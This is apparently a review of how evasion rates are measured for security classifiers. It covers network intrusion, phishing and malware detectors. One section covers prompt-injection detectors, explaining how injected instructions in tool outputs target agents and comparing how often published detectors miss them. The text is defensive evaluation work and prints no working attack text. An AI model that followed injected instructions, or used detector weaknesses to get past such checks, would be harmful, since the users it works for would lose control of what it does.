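In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight attacks to alter records against one neural network, then tested the altered records on 14 other models. The data came from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and two device-traffic datasets, all converted to NetFlow, a format many working networks already use for traffic records. Alatawi used 6.3 million of its 12 million records.

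PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models. Alatawi gives the average success rate over all attacks and undefended models as 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results. The 56% figure fits the rest of the data. On average, the models detected 87% of the 230,879 unaltered malicious test records, but only 67% of the combined set after Alatawi added 205,224 altered ones, which implies that about 56% of the altered records evaded detection.

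By the same calculation, about 82% of the altered records evaded the network Alatawi had used to prepare them, about 71% evaded a random forest, and about 25% evaded LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The random forest and LightGBM both detected unaltered attacks very well, so their detection rates on those attacks did not predict this difference.

These rates cover all altered records, including those made from attacks that the models already missed. Counting only attacks the models had detected would lower the average from 56% to about 49%. In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues define transfer more narrowly, as the share of records that fool the target among those that fooled the surrogate. This definition separates transfer from failures to fool the surrogate, but it gives a different number from Alatawi's.

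Alatawi changed only the features and did not check whether real traffic could produce the altered values. The three attacks that transferred best in this test had produced no valid records against Grini and colleagues' convolutional network. Their success rates could therefore be far lower on traffic that can actually occur.

The same problem affects Alatawi's defence, a group of LightGBM models with a third class for altered records. It reduced the average ASR to 3%, but Alatawi trained it on records altered by the same eight attacks used in the test, prepared on the same surrogate. A separate classifier could identify which attack had altered a record with 97% accuracy, so the attacks leave recognisable patterns. Those patterns may include impossible combinations of values. A defence that learns to detect such combinations would score well in this test but offer little protection against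 altered traffic that a computer could actually send.

Nassiri and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate each target's outputs, ran a version of PGD on it, and compared the result with a baseline of random changes of the same maximum size. The table gives the difference between the two rates for CIC-IDS2017, with the size of a change measured in standard deviations of each feature.

| Target | Size of change | Lead over random changes |
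|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.20 | 38.0 percentage points |
| XGBoost | 0.30 | 38.5 percentage points |
| TabICL, a similar pretrained model | 0.05 | 35.1 percentage points |
| TabICL | 0.50 | 0.6 percentage points |

With large changes, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so a high attack success rate in that case would mostly reflect the model's general instability. On N-BaIoT, by contrast, the attack's largest changes altered XGBoost's prediction on 64.7% of the records, compared with 26.1% for random changes of the same size.

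Nassiri and colleagues attacked only records that the model had classified correctly, but they counted any change in classification as a success. Their rates may therefore include benign records misclassified as malicious, which would not help an attacker. They allowed changes to every feature and did not enforce traffic rules, and they present the results as weaknesses of the models that may not be exploitable on a network.

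### Choosing a dataset

Goldschmidt and Chudá advise researchers to define the task first, for example detecting slow denial-of-service attacks on medium-sized company networks, and then look for recent data with suitable attacks and a similar network. They do not recommend particular datasets. Researchers should read the documentation and inspect the data, because even well-documented datasets contain wrong timestamps and labels. A popular dataset allows comparison with earlier work, but researchers should also use a newer one.

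Their advice largely matches the checklist for a realistic test, including time order, simple baselines and repeated runs. They also recommend testing on more than one dataset and removing or generalising features that can reveal the label, such as addresses, ports and timestamps. They advise against merging datasets, because a classifier can learn which network a record came from.

NF-UQ-NIDS merges several datasets into a common format, so researchers can train on one of the source datasets and test on another without changing the features. However, if one source network supplied most of the records for a type of attack, a classifier could detect that attack by recognising the network.

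### What a success rate on these datasets can show

As with the attacks on EMBER and MalConv, an attack success rate on these datasets is most useful for comparing attacks or defences within one experiment. Feature-space tests can also show that a detector relies on a feature an attacker can easily change, such as the time between packets. Both uses work better when the records have been corrected and the duplicates removed.

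The rates are a poor guide to how many attacks would get through on a working network, partly because the benign traffic is artificial. Only 17% of the surveyed datasets use purely real normal traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe simulated traffic as often too simple, which makes attacks easier to distinguish from it. A detector tuned on such traffic would probably raise more false alarms on an office network. Its operator would then have to raise the threshold, which would let more attacks through, both altered and unaltered.

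A stronger test would change the packets, check that the attack still works, and extract the features again before running the detector on them. UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 both include packet captures, so researchers can at least start from the original traffic. Replaying it is harder when an attack depends on the victim's replies, because most replay tools send recorded packets without adjusting to the responses.

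## Phishing and prompt-injection classifiers, 2018–2026

A phishing page imitates a bank, shop or other trusted site to collect passwords or payment details. Researchers can alter one for a test more easily than they can alter network traffic, because the attacker writes the whole page and needs no reply from a victim's machine. The pages often disappear within days, which makes them harder to collect.

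### Short-lived pages

Most phishing datasets start from public feeds of suspicious web addresses. PhishTank has collected reports from volunteers since 2006, and *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) gives its total as over 1.9 million. The same survey lists more than 4.7 million attacks from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, and describes OpenPhish, which gathers addresses automatically. Researchers often take benign pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

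A researcher who starts from a feed has to fetch each page before it goes offline. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) reports that phishing pages last about 2.25 days on average. Hosting companies and the owners of hacked sites take the pages down, so a late fetch may return an error, a takedown notice or the site's normal content. If the researcher saves that as "phishing", a classifier that correctly calls it benign appears to miss an attack, as with the mislabelled records in CIC-IDS2017. Some phishing sites cause the same labelling error by showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner.

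Frequent checks reduce the problem. *Know Your Phish* (2015) describes hourly checks of PhishTank. *PhishSim* (2022) describes checks every three hours, with 9,034 of roughly 13,300 pages remaining after cleaning. For *PhreshPhish* (2025), Dalton, Pargi and colleagues used real browsers to fetch pages within minutes of a report.

Old phishing datasets are also hard to rebuild because the pages at their addresses are usually gone, whereas a researcher with the hash of a malicious program may still find the file. A useful phishing dataset therefore has to include the pages themselves. Dalton and colleagues counted 63 phishing datasets on five hosting sites, and only six contained both addresses and HTML, the code that a browser displays as a page.

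Their own dataset covers July 2024 to December 2025, with newer pages in the test set. They removed test pages that closely resembled a training page, because criminals build many sites from the same kit. They also released test sets in which phishing makes up between 0.05% and 5% of the pages. Suppose a detector catches 95% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. About 83% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of the pages were phishing, but only about 4.5% would be correct if 0.05% were.

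### Kinds of phishing detector

Some phishing detectors use only a page's URL, with features such as its length and number of subdomains. Others examine the page's HTML, for example how many links lead to other sites. Many combine the two.

Brand-based detectors compare a page's screenshot or logo with a reference list of known brands and raise an alarm if the page looks like a brand's site but has the wrong address. Researchers have tested attacks on two published examples, VisualPhishNet (2020) and Phishpedia (2021). These detectors don't need phishing pages for training, but they usually take longer to classify a page. *PhishLang* (2024) cites work showing that small pixel changes can mislead image-based detectors.

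No trained phishing model seems to have become a standard target the way EMBER's did. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) lists 14 earlier attack studies. Only six of them altered actual pages or addresses, while the others changed features.

### SpacePhish: changing the page or the features

Apruzzese and colleagues classify attacks by the point at which the change enters the detector. An attacker can alter:

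- the page or its address, before the detector receives it
- the features during extraction, before the detector checks them for impossible values
- the finished feature list, after those checks

They use this scheme to defend feature-space tests against Pierazzi and colleagues' objection that an altered feature list may match no real object. They argue that an attacker who can write to the detector's memory needs no matching page. This could apply to a phishing filter on a hacked computer, but someone with that much control could probably change the verdict directly, and ordinary phishers control only the page and its address.

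Apruzzese and colleagues used two datasets of saved web pages. One had 1,012 phishing and 4,499 legitimate pages and came from *DeltaPhish* (2017), a detector that compares a suspicious page with the homepage of the site hosting it. The other was a sample of 2,000 phishing and 2,000 legitimate pages from a collection on Zenodo, a research archive. They trained logistic regression models, random forests and neural networks on address features, page features or both. They repeated this with 50 random splits of each dataset, which produced 900 models, and ran 12 attacks on each model.

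The attacks that took the least effort were simple changes to the address, the HTML or both, made without querying the detector. On the DeltaPhish data, changing both cut the detection rate of logistic regression from 86% to 36%, and those of the random forest and the neural network from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo pages, the neural network's detection rate fell by a small but statistically significant amount, and the random forest's did not fall significantly. All of these results are for models that used both address and HTML features.

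Blind changes can also make phishing pages easier to detect. A random forest using only address features detected 56% of the DeltaPhish phishing pages before the attack and about 84% after it. The rule that links detection rates before and after an attack assumes that no page becomes easier to detect, so it would give a negative success rate here. Testers need to record the verdict on each page before and after the change.

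Altering the finished feature list did far more damage than changing the page or intervening during extraction. On the DeltaPhish data, every model that relied on page features classified all the lists in which those features had been altered as legitimate, but the same models were much more robust to the other two attacks. Feature changes during extraction sometimes had much the same effect as changes to the page. However, the neural network trained on Zenodo pages was more robust to altered features than to altered pages, so a feature-space test is not always the worst case.

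The low-effort changes also lowered the scores of phishing detectors in an evasion contest, according to *SpacePhish Description and Resources* (2022). For comparison, Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on Google Chrome's phishing filter that took more than 24 hours of constant queries.

Researchers still use the altered pages as a fixed test. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports that its detector lost some accuracy on the DeltaPhish pages but remained robust overall, whereas earlier detectors had lost up to 50%. That figure appears to match the drop for logistic regression, the weakest of the three models, so it is an easy standard to beat. The pages were also altered to target features that a newer detector may not use.

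A phishing page that passes the filter still has to deceive a person, so a success rate measured only on the filter does not show how many users the page would deceive. Yuan, one of the SpacePhish researchers, reports in a thesis that users are more likely to notice altered phishing pages that contain typing errors.

### Prompt-injection detectors and their test sets

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or place it where the model will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a program the model has to analyse. Agents, language models that can use tools such as a calendar or a bank account, are particularly exposed because those tools return text written by other people. A prompt-injection detector is usually a smaller model that reads the text first, scores it and blocks it if the score is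 too high.

Anyone can download many of these detectors, so different teams can test the same weights. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 of them, and *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) presents a test built around false alarms. The main public test sets differ in where their attacks and harmless text come from.

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Attack text inserted into emails, tables and programming answers | The same material without the attack |
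| InjecAgent | Instructions aimed at agents that use tools | None in Liu's test |
| AgentDojo | Templates placed in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack data | Tool outputs from the same tasks |
| τ-bench | None of its own, so Liu inserted InjecAgent's into product names | Tool outputs from simulated customer service |
| NotInject | None | Prompts containing words typical of attacks |
| PIDS-Bench | Three public collections (SPML, Qualifire and deepset), plus paraphrases by a language model | Rewritten everyday requests, and 1,472 prompts that resemble attacks |

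AgentDojo and τ-bench supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, so every output was harmless. Liu then placed attacks in the data, repeated the calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one.

### Detection and false alarms on tool outputs

The table shows each detector's false positive rate (FPR) on harmless tool outputs at its default threshold. It shows the true positive rate (TPR) on each test set at a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on that set. Liu chose that threshold using the test data, which slightly favours the detectors.

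| Detector | Year | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 2023 | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 2023 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2024 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 2024 | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| TestSavant-L | 2024 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
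| Prompt Guard 1 | 2024 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard | 2025 | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2025 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2025 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2025 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 2026 | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
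| Prismor-1.5B | 2026 | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 2026 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 2026 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's detection rate on AgentDojo depends heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, it caught about 74% of the injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs mixed in with them. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

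False alarms add up over a task, because an agent may need several tool outputs and one blocked output can stop the task. In the clean AgentDojo runs, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of outputs but would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. One flagged output was a message confirming a password change.

A detector's detection rank on one test set was a poor guide to its rank on another. Liu compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when they are identical and is near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. False-alarm rankings were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

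Training data explains part of this. PIGuard's training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These contain none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training set also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, as short prompts. Inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine instructions are too few to make the small difference meaningful, but training on the attack text clearly gave PIGuard no large advantage. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no text from the test attacks in the five training sources checked.

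Horizon-Labs's 100% result is also based on less evidence than 584 distinct injected outputs would provide, because its 584 outputs reuse the same 62 instructions. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu expects lower detection against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

People who write about security use many of the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim selected 872 security-related prompts by topic from public conversation datasets and wrote another 600. A second annotator, who could not see the original labels, agreed with them on whether the prompt was benign for 199 of 200 sampled prompts.

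| Detector, default threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 18.0% |

Llama Guard's low detection rate is unsurprising because it is a general safety classifier. ProtectAI v2 caught far more attacks here than Prompt Guard 2, but Prompt Guard 2 caught more on AgentDojo. The two tests use different text and thresholds. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flags so many harmless tool outputs that its threshold has to be much higher to reach an FPR of 1%, and most attacks then score below it.

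Shire and Kim also trained three detectors. The best had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data, where it flagged 1.2% of benign prompts, but it flagged 31% of the lookalikes from public conversations. No threshold for any of the three detectors reduced the false-alarm rate on those lookalikes to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts Shire and Kim had written, but many remained on those from real conversations, so a developer who tests only on examples written in-house could easily miss the problem.

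A list of suspicious phrases caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 22.9% of the harmless lookalikes, which suggests that vocabulary alone causes many false alarms. Both rates come from deliberately difficult text, and the false-positive rate in everyday use would depend on how often people discuss the same topics.

### Passing the detector or making the model act

For Shire and Kim, an attack succeeds when the detector labels it benign. AgentDojo, InjecAgent and BIPIA originally measured something else, namely whether the language model or agent follows the injected instruction. The two rates are related as follows:

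share of injections that make the model act = share that pass the detector × share of the passing texts that the model obeys

Suppose a detector blocks 700 of 1,000 injected texts, and the model follows the instructions in 60 of the 300 that pass. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30% against the detector and 6% against the whole system. If the model would have followed the instructions in 100 of the 1,000 texts without a detector, the detector blocked 70% of the texts but prevented only 40% of the successful attacks. The percentages differ because the texts it missed were more likely to work on the model than those it blocked.

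The example also shows why a tester cannot combine rates from separate experiments. Multiplying the 30% rate at which texts pass the detector by the 10% rate at which the model obeys them without a detector gives 3%, half the true rate. The tester has to run the detector and the model together on the same texts.

Similarly, malware altered to evade a classifier may no longer work, but a tester can check by running it. Whether an injected text works is harder to check because it depends on a second model, the language model that receives the text. The developer may update that model at any time, and it may respond differently to the same text on another attempt. An attack success rate (ASR) for the whole system should therefore be reported with the language model's name and version and the number of attempts per text.

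Test sets also differ in which actions count as attacks. AgentDojo's injections are all instructions to do something consequential, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, and no detector in Liu's comparison except PIGuard caught more than 39% of those.

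## New Windows datasets and fairer comparisons, 2024–2026

The main public datasets for Windows malware detection stop in 2018 (EMBER), 2019 (SOREL-20M) and 2020 (BODMAS). Researchers have since released newer ones and tried to make results on different detectors easier to compare. EMBER2024 has recent files for training and testing, RawMal-TF has complete malicious programs that attack tools can alter, and MB-24+ has monthly batches of malware for testing regularly updated detectors.

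### The files and labels of EMBER2024

Joyce and colleagues collected 3,238,315 files that first reached VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. About 89% are Windows programs, in 32-bit, 64-bit and .NET formats. The rest are Android apps, Linux programs (ELF files) and PDFs. Apart from a small separate set described below, the dataset has 50,500 files from each of 64 weeks, half of them malicious. The first 52 weeks form the training set of 2,626,000 files, and the last 12 form the test set of 606,000.

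The labels come from antivirus verdicts, as in the original EMBER. Joyce and colleagues looked up each file within a day of its first submission and again at least 90 days later, which gave antivirus companies time to study it. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it in the later scan and malicious if at least five did, and they left out files with one to four detections. Products that share an engine or exchange data do not count separately. The original EMBER required more than 40 detections for a malicious label, so the new rule admits malware that many products still miss.

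Joyce and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, but only within the same week, so close copies of one program can still appear in both the training and test sets. Twelve large families make up 34% of the malicious files.

The time split depends on VirusTotal's record of when someone first submitted each file. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, tested whether researchers could do without that record. A Windows program carries a compilation date, but that date can be false, and they found that it often differs from the first submission date in both benign and malicious programs. They then trained boosted trees and a version of MalConv to estimate the submission date from the file itself. The errors spanned a large part of EMBER2024's collection period, and none of the models could put files into a useful chronological order.

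A team that wants to split its own files by date therefore needs outside records, which many academics cannot get. Even those records show only that a file existed by a certain date, not when it was created. Raff and Kapoor, both of the security company CrowdStrike, know of files that existed for months or years before reaching any service that keeps such records, so a few "new" test files may be older than some training files.

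### New features and 14 models

Version 3 of the EMBER features adds details of a program's digital signature, traces left by the software that built it, and 88 warnings that the parsing library can raise about a malformed file. It also searches for 76 text patterns. Only the first 696 of its 2,568 numbers apply to Android, Linux and PDF files, since the others describe the Windows format. The new software reads files with pefile, a library that needs no other packages, so researchers should avoid the trouble they had with the 2018 version.

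Hugging Face's *EMBER2024 Classifiers* page hosts 14 trained boosted-tree models. Eight detect malware: one covers all six file formats, one covers all Windows programs, and six cover a single format each. Another classifies malware by family, and the last five predict tags such as a file's behaviour or packer. Reports of attacks on "EMBER2024" should specify which of the eight detectors was attacked.

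According to the project's documentation, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, anyone can download the features by format or by set. Joyce and colleagues could not release the original files, but they published code that fetches them from VirusTotal for users with an access key. The code can also build a new dataset from later files by the same rules.

The detector had a true positive rate (TPR) of 94.48% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on all six formats combined. The rate for Windows programs alone is probably higher. Joyce and colleagues report that the model trained on all formats had an area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) of 0.9982 on Windows programs and 0.9726 on Android apps. ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. All the test files arrived within 12 weeks of the last training file, so these results do not show how well the detector would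 work after a year without retraining.

### The challenge set

The blog post *EMBER2024: Advancing the Training of Cybersecurity ML Models Against Evasive Malware* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes the original EMBER as too easy. The first EMBER model already had a ROC AUC of 0.99911, which left almost no room for better methods to show an improvement. For a harder test, Joyce and colleagues gave EMBER2024 a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first but at least five flagged later.

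They report no TPR at a fixed FPR for the challenge set, so there is no figure directly comparable to the 94.48%. Instead, they report areas under curves, calculated by combining the challenge files with the benign files of the test set. The model trained on all formats had a ROC AUC of 0.9969 on the test set and 0.9542 on the challenge set, which means the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores below a randomly chosen benign one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%.

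The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) fell much further, from 0.9971 to 0.5722. PR AUC averages the share of alarms that are correct over all detection rates, so it depends on how common malware is, and some of the fall comes from the challenge set's smaller proportion of malware. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the test set, where half the files are malicious, but only 0.02 on the challenge set, which has 303,000 benign files and 6,315 malicious ones.

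The same caution applies to comparisons between formats. The table shows results for the models trained on a single format.

| Format | Challenge files | Malicious share in the challenge test | PR AUC, test set | PR AUC, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 32-bit | 3,225 | 1.8% | 0.9986 | 0.6646 |
| Windows 64-bit | 814 | 1.3% | 0.9990 | 0.4651 |
| .NET | 805 | 2.6% | 0.9981 | 0.8539 |
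| Android | 256 | 1.1% | 0.9877 | 0.2374 |
| Linux | 386 | 11.4% | 0.9933 | 0.6008 |
| PDF | 805 | 11.8% | 0.9933 | 0.7841 |

The Android figure is especially low, though the model trained on all formats scored 0.7644 on the same files. With only 256 malicious apps and about 24,000 benign ones, a few hundred benign apps with very high scores would be enough to make the PR AUC very low.

New malware families were easier to detect than the challenge files. The test set includes 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set. When these were combined with the benign test files, the PR AUC was 0.8992, although only 0.9% of the files were malware.

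The challenge set is also a poor test of how a detector handles future malware, because Joyce and colleagues gathered it over all 64 weeks to make it as large as possible. Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of its 4,868 Windows files first appeared after the training period, and they used only those files for their own results. A tester who wants a strict time split has to do the same.

### Missed files and attacked files

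The way Joyce and colleagues chose the challenge set does not show that anyone altered the files to evade a classifier, although *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh et al., 2026) calls the set "adversarial". Antivirus products can miss a program because it belongs to a new family, a packer hides its code, or nobody has written a signature for it yet. Some of the malware's writers may have tested it against antivirus products before releasing it, but the dataset does not record this.

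An attack success rate (ASR) compares a file before and after it is altered. The challenge set has one version of each file, so a tester can measure only how many files the detector misses. A high miss rate shows that the detector has trouble with malware that other products also found difficult, but not how much an attacker could gain by changing a file.

A detector can easily improve on one kind of test without improving on the other. For example, training a detector on the output of one attack tool might cut that tool's success rate from 60% to 5%, but the detector may miss as many challenge files as before because those files do not contain the tool's changes. Adding newer malware to the training set could improve detection of challenge files but leave the detector just as easy to evade with the tool.

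The samples are also biased in different ways. The challenge files are hard for the products on VirusTotal, many of which use machine learning, so a classifier will do worse on them if it makes similar mistakes to those products. The challenge set excludes malware that every product still missed at the later scan, and the labelling rule would count such malware as benign. In a set of deliberately attacked files, the difficulty depends on the tool that altered them and the model they were meant to evade.

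### An adversarial dataset made from RawMal-TF

RawMal-TF, which Bálik, Jureček and Stamp released in 2025, contains complete malicious files from public malware archives. One part sorts them into 17 families, using names in the archives. The other sorts them into 14 types, such as trojan, spyware and dropper, using combined antivirus verdicts. Both parts leave out any family or type with fewer than 1,000 files.

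Košťál and Jureček altered these files with their five attack tools in six configurations, because they ran one tool, MalwareTotal, against both the 2018 EMBER model and the EMBER2024 model. They kept at most one altered version of each source file, choosing the one with the lowest score from the 2018 model and preferring versions at most 1.5 times the original size. This produced 44,347 altered files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type.

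Košťál and Jureček report that, among files EMBER had detected before the attack, 98.35% of the family files and 92.20% of the type files evaded it afterward. These rates are for the best result across all the tools, not for any single tool. To match them, an attacker would have to run every tool and use the target's scores to pick the best result.

EMBER had detected only 42.1% of the unaltered family files and 73.4% of the unaltered type files, so the choice of denominator matters a great deal. These are the counts behind the rates:

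| | By family | By type |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | 44,607 | 34,327 |
| Detected before the attack | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Detected before and missed after | 18,441 | 23,239 |
| Altered files in the dataset | 44,347 | 33,596 |
| Altered files that EMBER misses | 41,037 | 31,413 |

And these are the rates that different ways of counting would give:

| Way of counting | By family | By type |
|---|---|---|
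| Newly missed files ÷ files detected before | 98.35% | 92.20% |
| Newly missed files ÷ all source files | 41.3% | 67.7% |
| All missed altered files ÷ all altered files | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| All missed files ÷ all source files, if the attacker alters only detected files | About 99% | About 94% |

The last row assumes that the attacker does not alter files that EMBER already missed, so they still evade detection. Its figure is higher than that of the row above because altering such files can cause EMBER to detect them. This happened with 3,001 family files, all but one of which were altered by Pesidious, a tool aimed at a different classifier.

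The first method makes the family files look easier to disguise, and the second makes them look much harder. Both results are misleading because EMBER missed 57.9% of the family files before they were altered. The first method's 92.5% includes those files, so it overstates the attack's success. The second method doesn't count them as successes, so no attack could have scored more than 42.1%, and the low figure reflects the weakness of the detector. The rate over detected files is the best of these measures for judging the attack.

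Even the rate over detected files has two weaknesses. Košťál and Jureček used the threshold of 0.871 from the 2017 model and did not check what false positive rate it gives on the 2018 model. They also did not test whether the altered programs still worked. Pesidious supplied 47.5% of the final family files. It sometimes returned the same program for several inputs, or returned the input unchanged. Košťál and Jureček replaced those files, but an unknown share of the rest may be broken.

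The EMBER2024 model was harder to attack. It detected 97.6% of the unaltered family files, and Košťál and Jureček report that the tools they ran against it seldom succeeded, but they do not give a rate. A low success rate would mean more against the new model than against the old one, because the new model detects far more of these files when they are unaltered.

Košťál and Jureček also used the altered files in a poisoning experiment. They trained a new classifier on RawMal-TF's features, and 26.1% of the altered family files evaded it. When they replaced 0.5% of the training data with altered malware labelled as benign, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The classifier's F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning. Adversarial training, which adds altered files with correct labels, generally lowered the evasion rate.

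### Testing a detector that changes every month

A published model such as EMBER stays the same for years, but companies retrain their detectors as malware changes. Researchers can imitate this retraining with the MB-24+ collection. Li and colleagues used it to test AdvDA, the detector that turns files into images. MB-24+ has 12,605 malicious files from the daily feed of MalwareBazaar, a malware-sharing site, and covers nine months of 2024 (March to May and July to December). In each month after March, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month of the collection.

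The 16,000 benign files are undated and come from clean installations of Windows and common applications. Li and colleagues treat benign software as unchanging, which breaks the *TESSERACT* rule that both classes should come from the same period. The benign files may also be too uniform, a problem MalConv's designers found with files from a Windows installation.

AdvDA learns from many older files and a few newer ones. Its training minimises

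error on older files + 0.5 × error on newer files + 0.02 × difference between the two groups

To measure the difference, a separate network tries to tell from AdvDA's internal features whether a file is old or new. AdvDA adjusts those features until the other network has trouble telling, so that what it learned from the older malware also applies to the newer. The test then works as follows:

1. Li and colleagues train AdvDA on files from March to May and 500 labelled files, malicious and benign, from July.
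2. They set the decision threshold on benign files, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1% or 2%.
3. They test the detector, with and without attacks, on malware from August.
4. They repeat the process with 500 files from August and a test on September, and so on until December.

This gives five monthly windows. Each update uses only the original files from spring and the 500 newer files from the latest month.

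### Nine models and two attacks

Li and colleagues compared the undefended AdvDA with eight adversarially trained versions. Six learned from images altered with PGD, the white-box attack on the feature space, and two from programs altered with MalGuise, the black-box attack that changes working files. All eight learned from altered versions of the newer files, but the use of older files varied among them.

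For PGD, Li and colleagues left the older files unaltered, altered them to cause errors, or altered them to make the model's prediction differ as much as possible from its prediction on the original. They trained each version at two strengths, letting a pixel change by 2 or 8 steps out of 255. For MalGuise, they left the older files unaltered or attacked them too.

The table gives averages over the five months and the three false positive rates. The attack columns show the ASR. The PGD attack, which uses 8 steps, is the stronger one.

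| Training | ASR, strong PGD | ASR, MalGuise | TPR before the attack | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Weak PGD, older files unaltered | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 hours |
| Weak PGD, older files altered to cause errors | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Weak PGD, older files altered to shift predictions | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 hours |
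| Strong PGD, older files unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 hours |
| Strong PGD, older files altered to cause errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Strong PGD, older files altered to shift predictions | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 hours |
| MalGuise, older files unaltered | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise, older files altered | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

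Training on PGD gave no dependable protection against MalGuise. The best of the six models reduced the rate from 12.9% to 10.2%, but the undefended model's rate had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points between months, so a 2.7-point reduction is weak evidence of protection. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Li and colleagues explain that PGD changes every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise makes a few local changes, so learning to ignore one kind of change does not teach a model to ignore the other.

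Protection against PGD also depended on the strength of the attack used in training. The version with an ASR of 75.9% in the table had an average ASR of only 3.2% against the weaker attack it was trained on.

The last row of the table shows why the detection rate has to accompany the ASR. That model has the lowest ASR against MalGuise, 3.2%, but it detects only 31.3% of unaltered malware. If each model's ASR holds for everything it detects, this one would stop about 30% of malware altered with MalGuise, compared with about 66% for the model trained on MalGuise with the older files unaltered and about 61% for the undefended AdvDA. Most of the extra training time was spent producing altered versions of the older files, which took nearly 18 hours a month.

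Li and colleagues recommend the less demanding MalGuise training for operators worried about altered programs. They suggest pairing it with a PGD-trained detector and flagging any file that either detector flags. They have not tested this pairing, which would also combine the two detectors' false alarms.

### The common malware set

Comparing nine models fairly is difficult when the attack success rate (ASR) counts only the files each model detected before the attack. Each model's rate is then based on different files, and a model that detects only blatant malware will tend to have a lower ASR.

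Li and colleagues avoided this by attacking only the common malware set, the files that all nine models detect at the chosen false positive rate. Every model then has the same denominator. The cost is a much smaller sample:

| FPR | August | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97 | 54 | 85 | 257 | 130 |
| 1% | 270 | 188 | 332 | 331 | 224 |
| 2% | 453 | 317 | 482 | 541 | 359 |

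MB-24+ has 1,337 malicious files for September, but only 54 of them are in the common set at an FPR of 0.5%. If seven of those 54 evaded a detector, the measured ASR would be 13%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. Averaging over five months reduces this uncertainty, although a simple average gives September's 54 files as much weight as November's 257.

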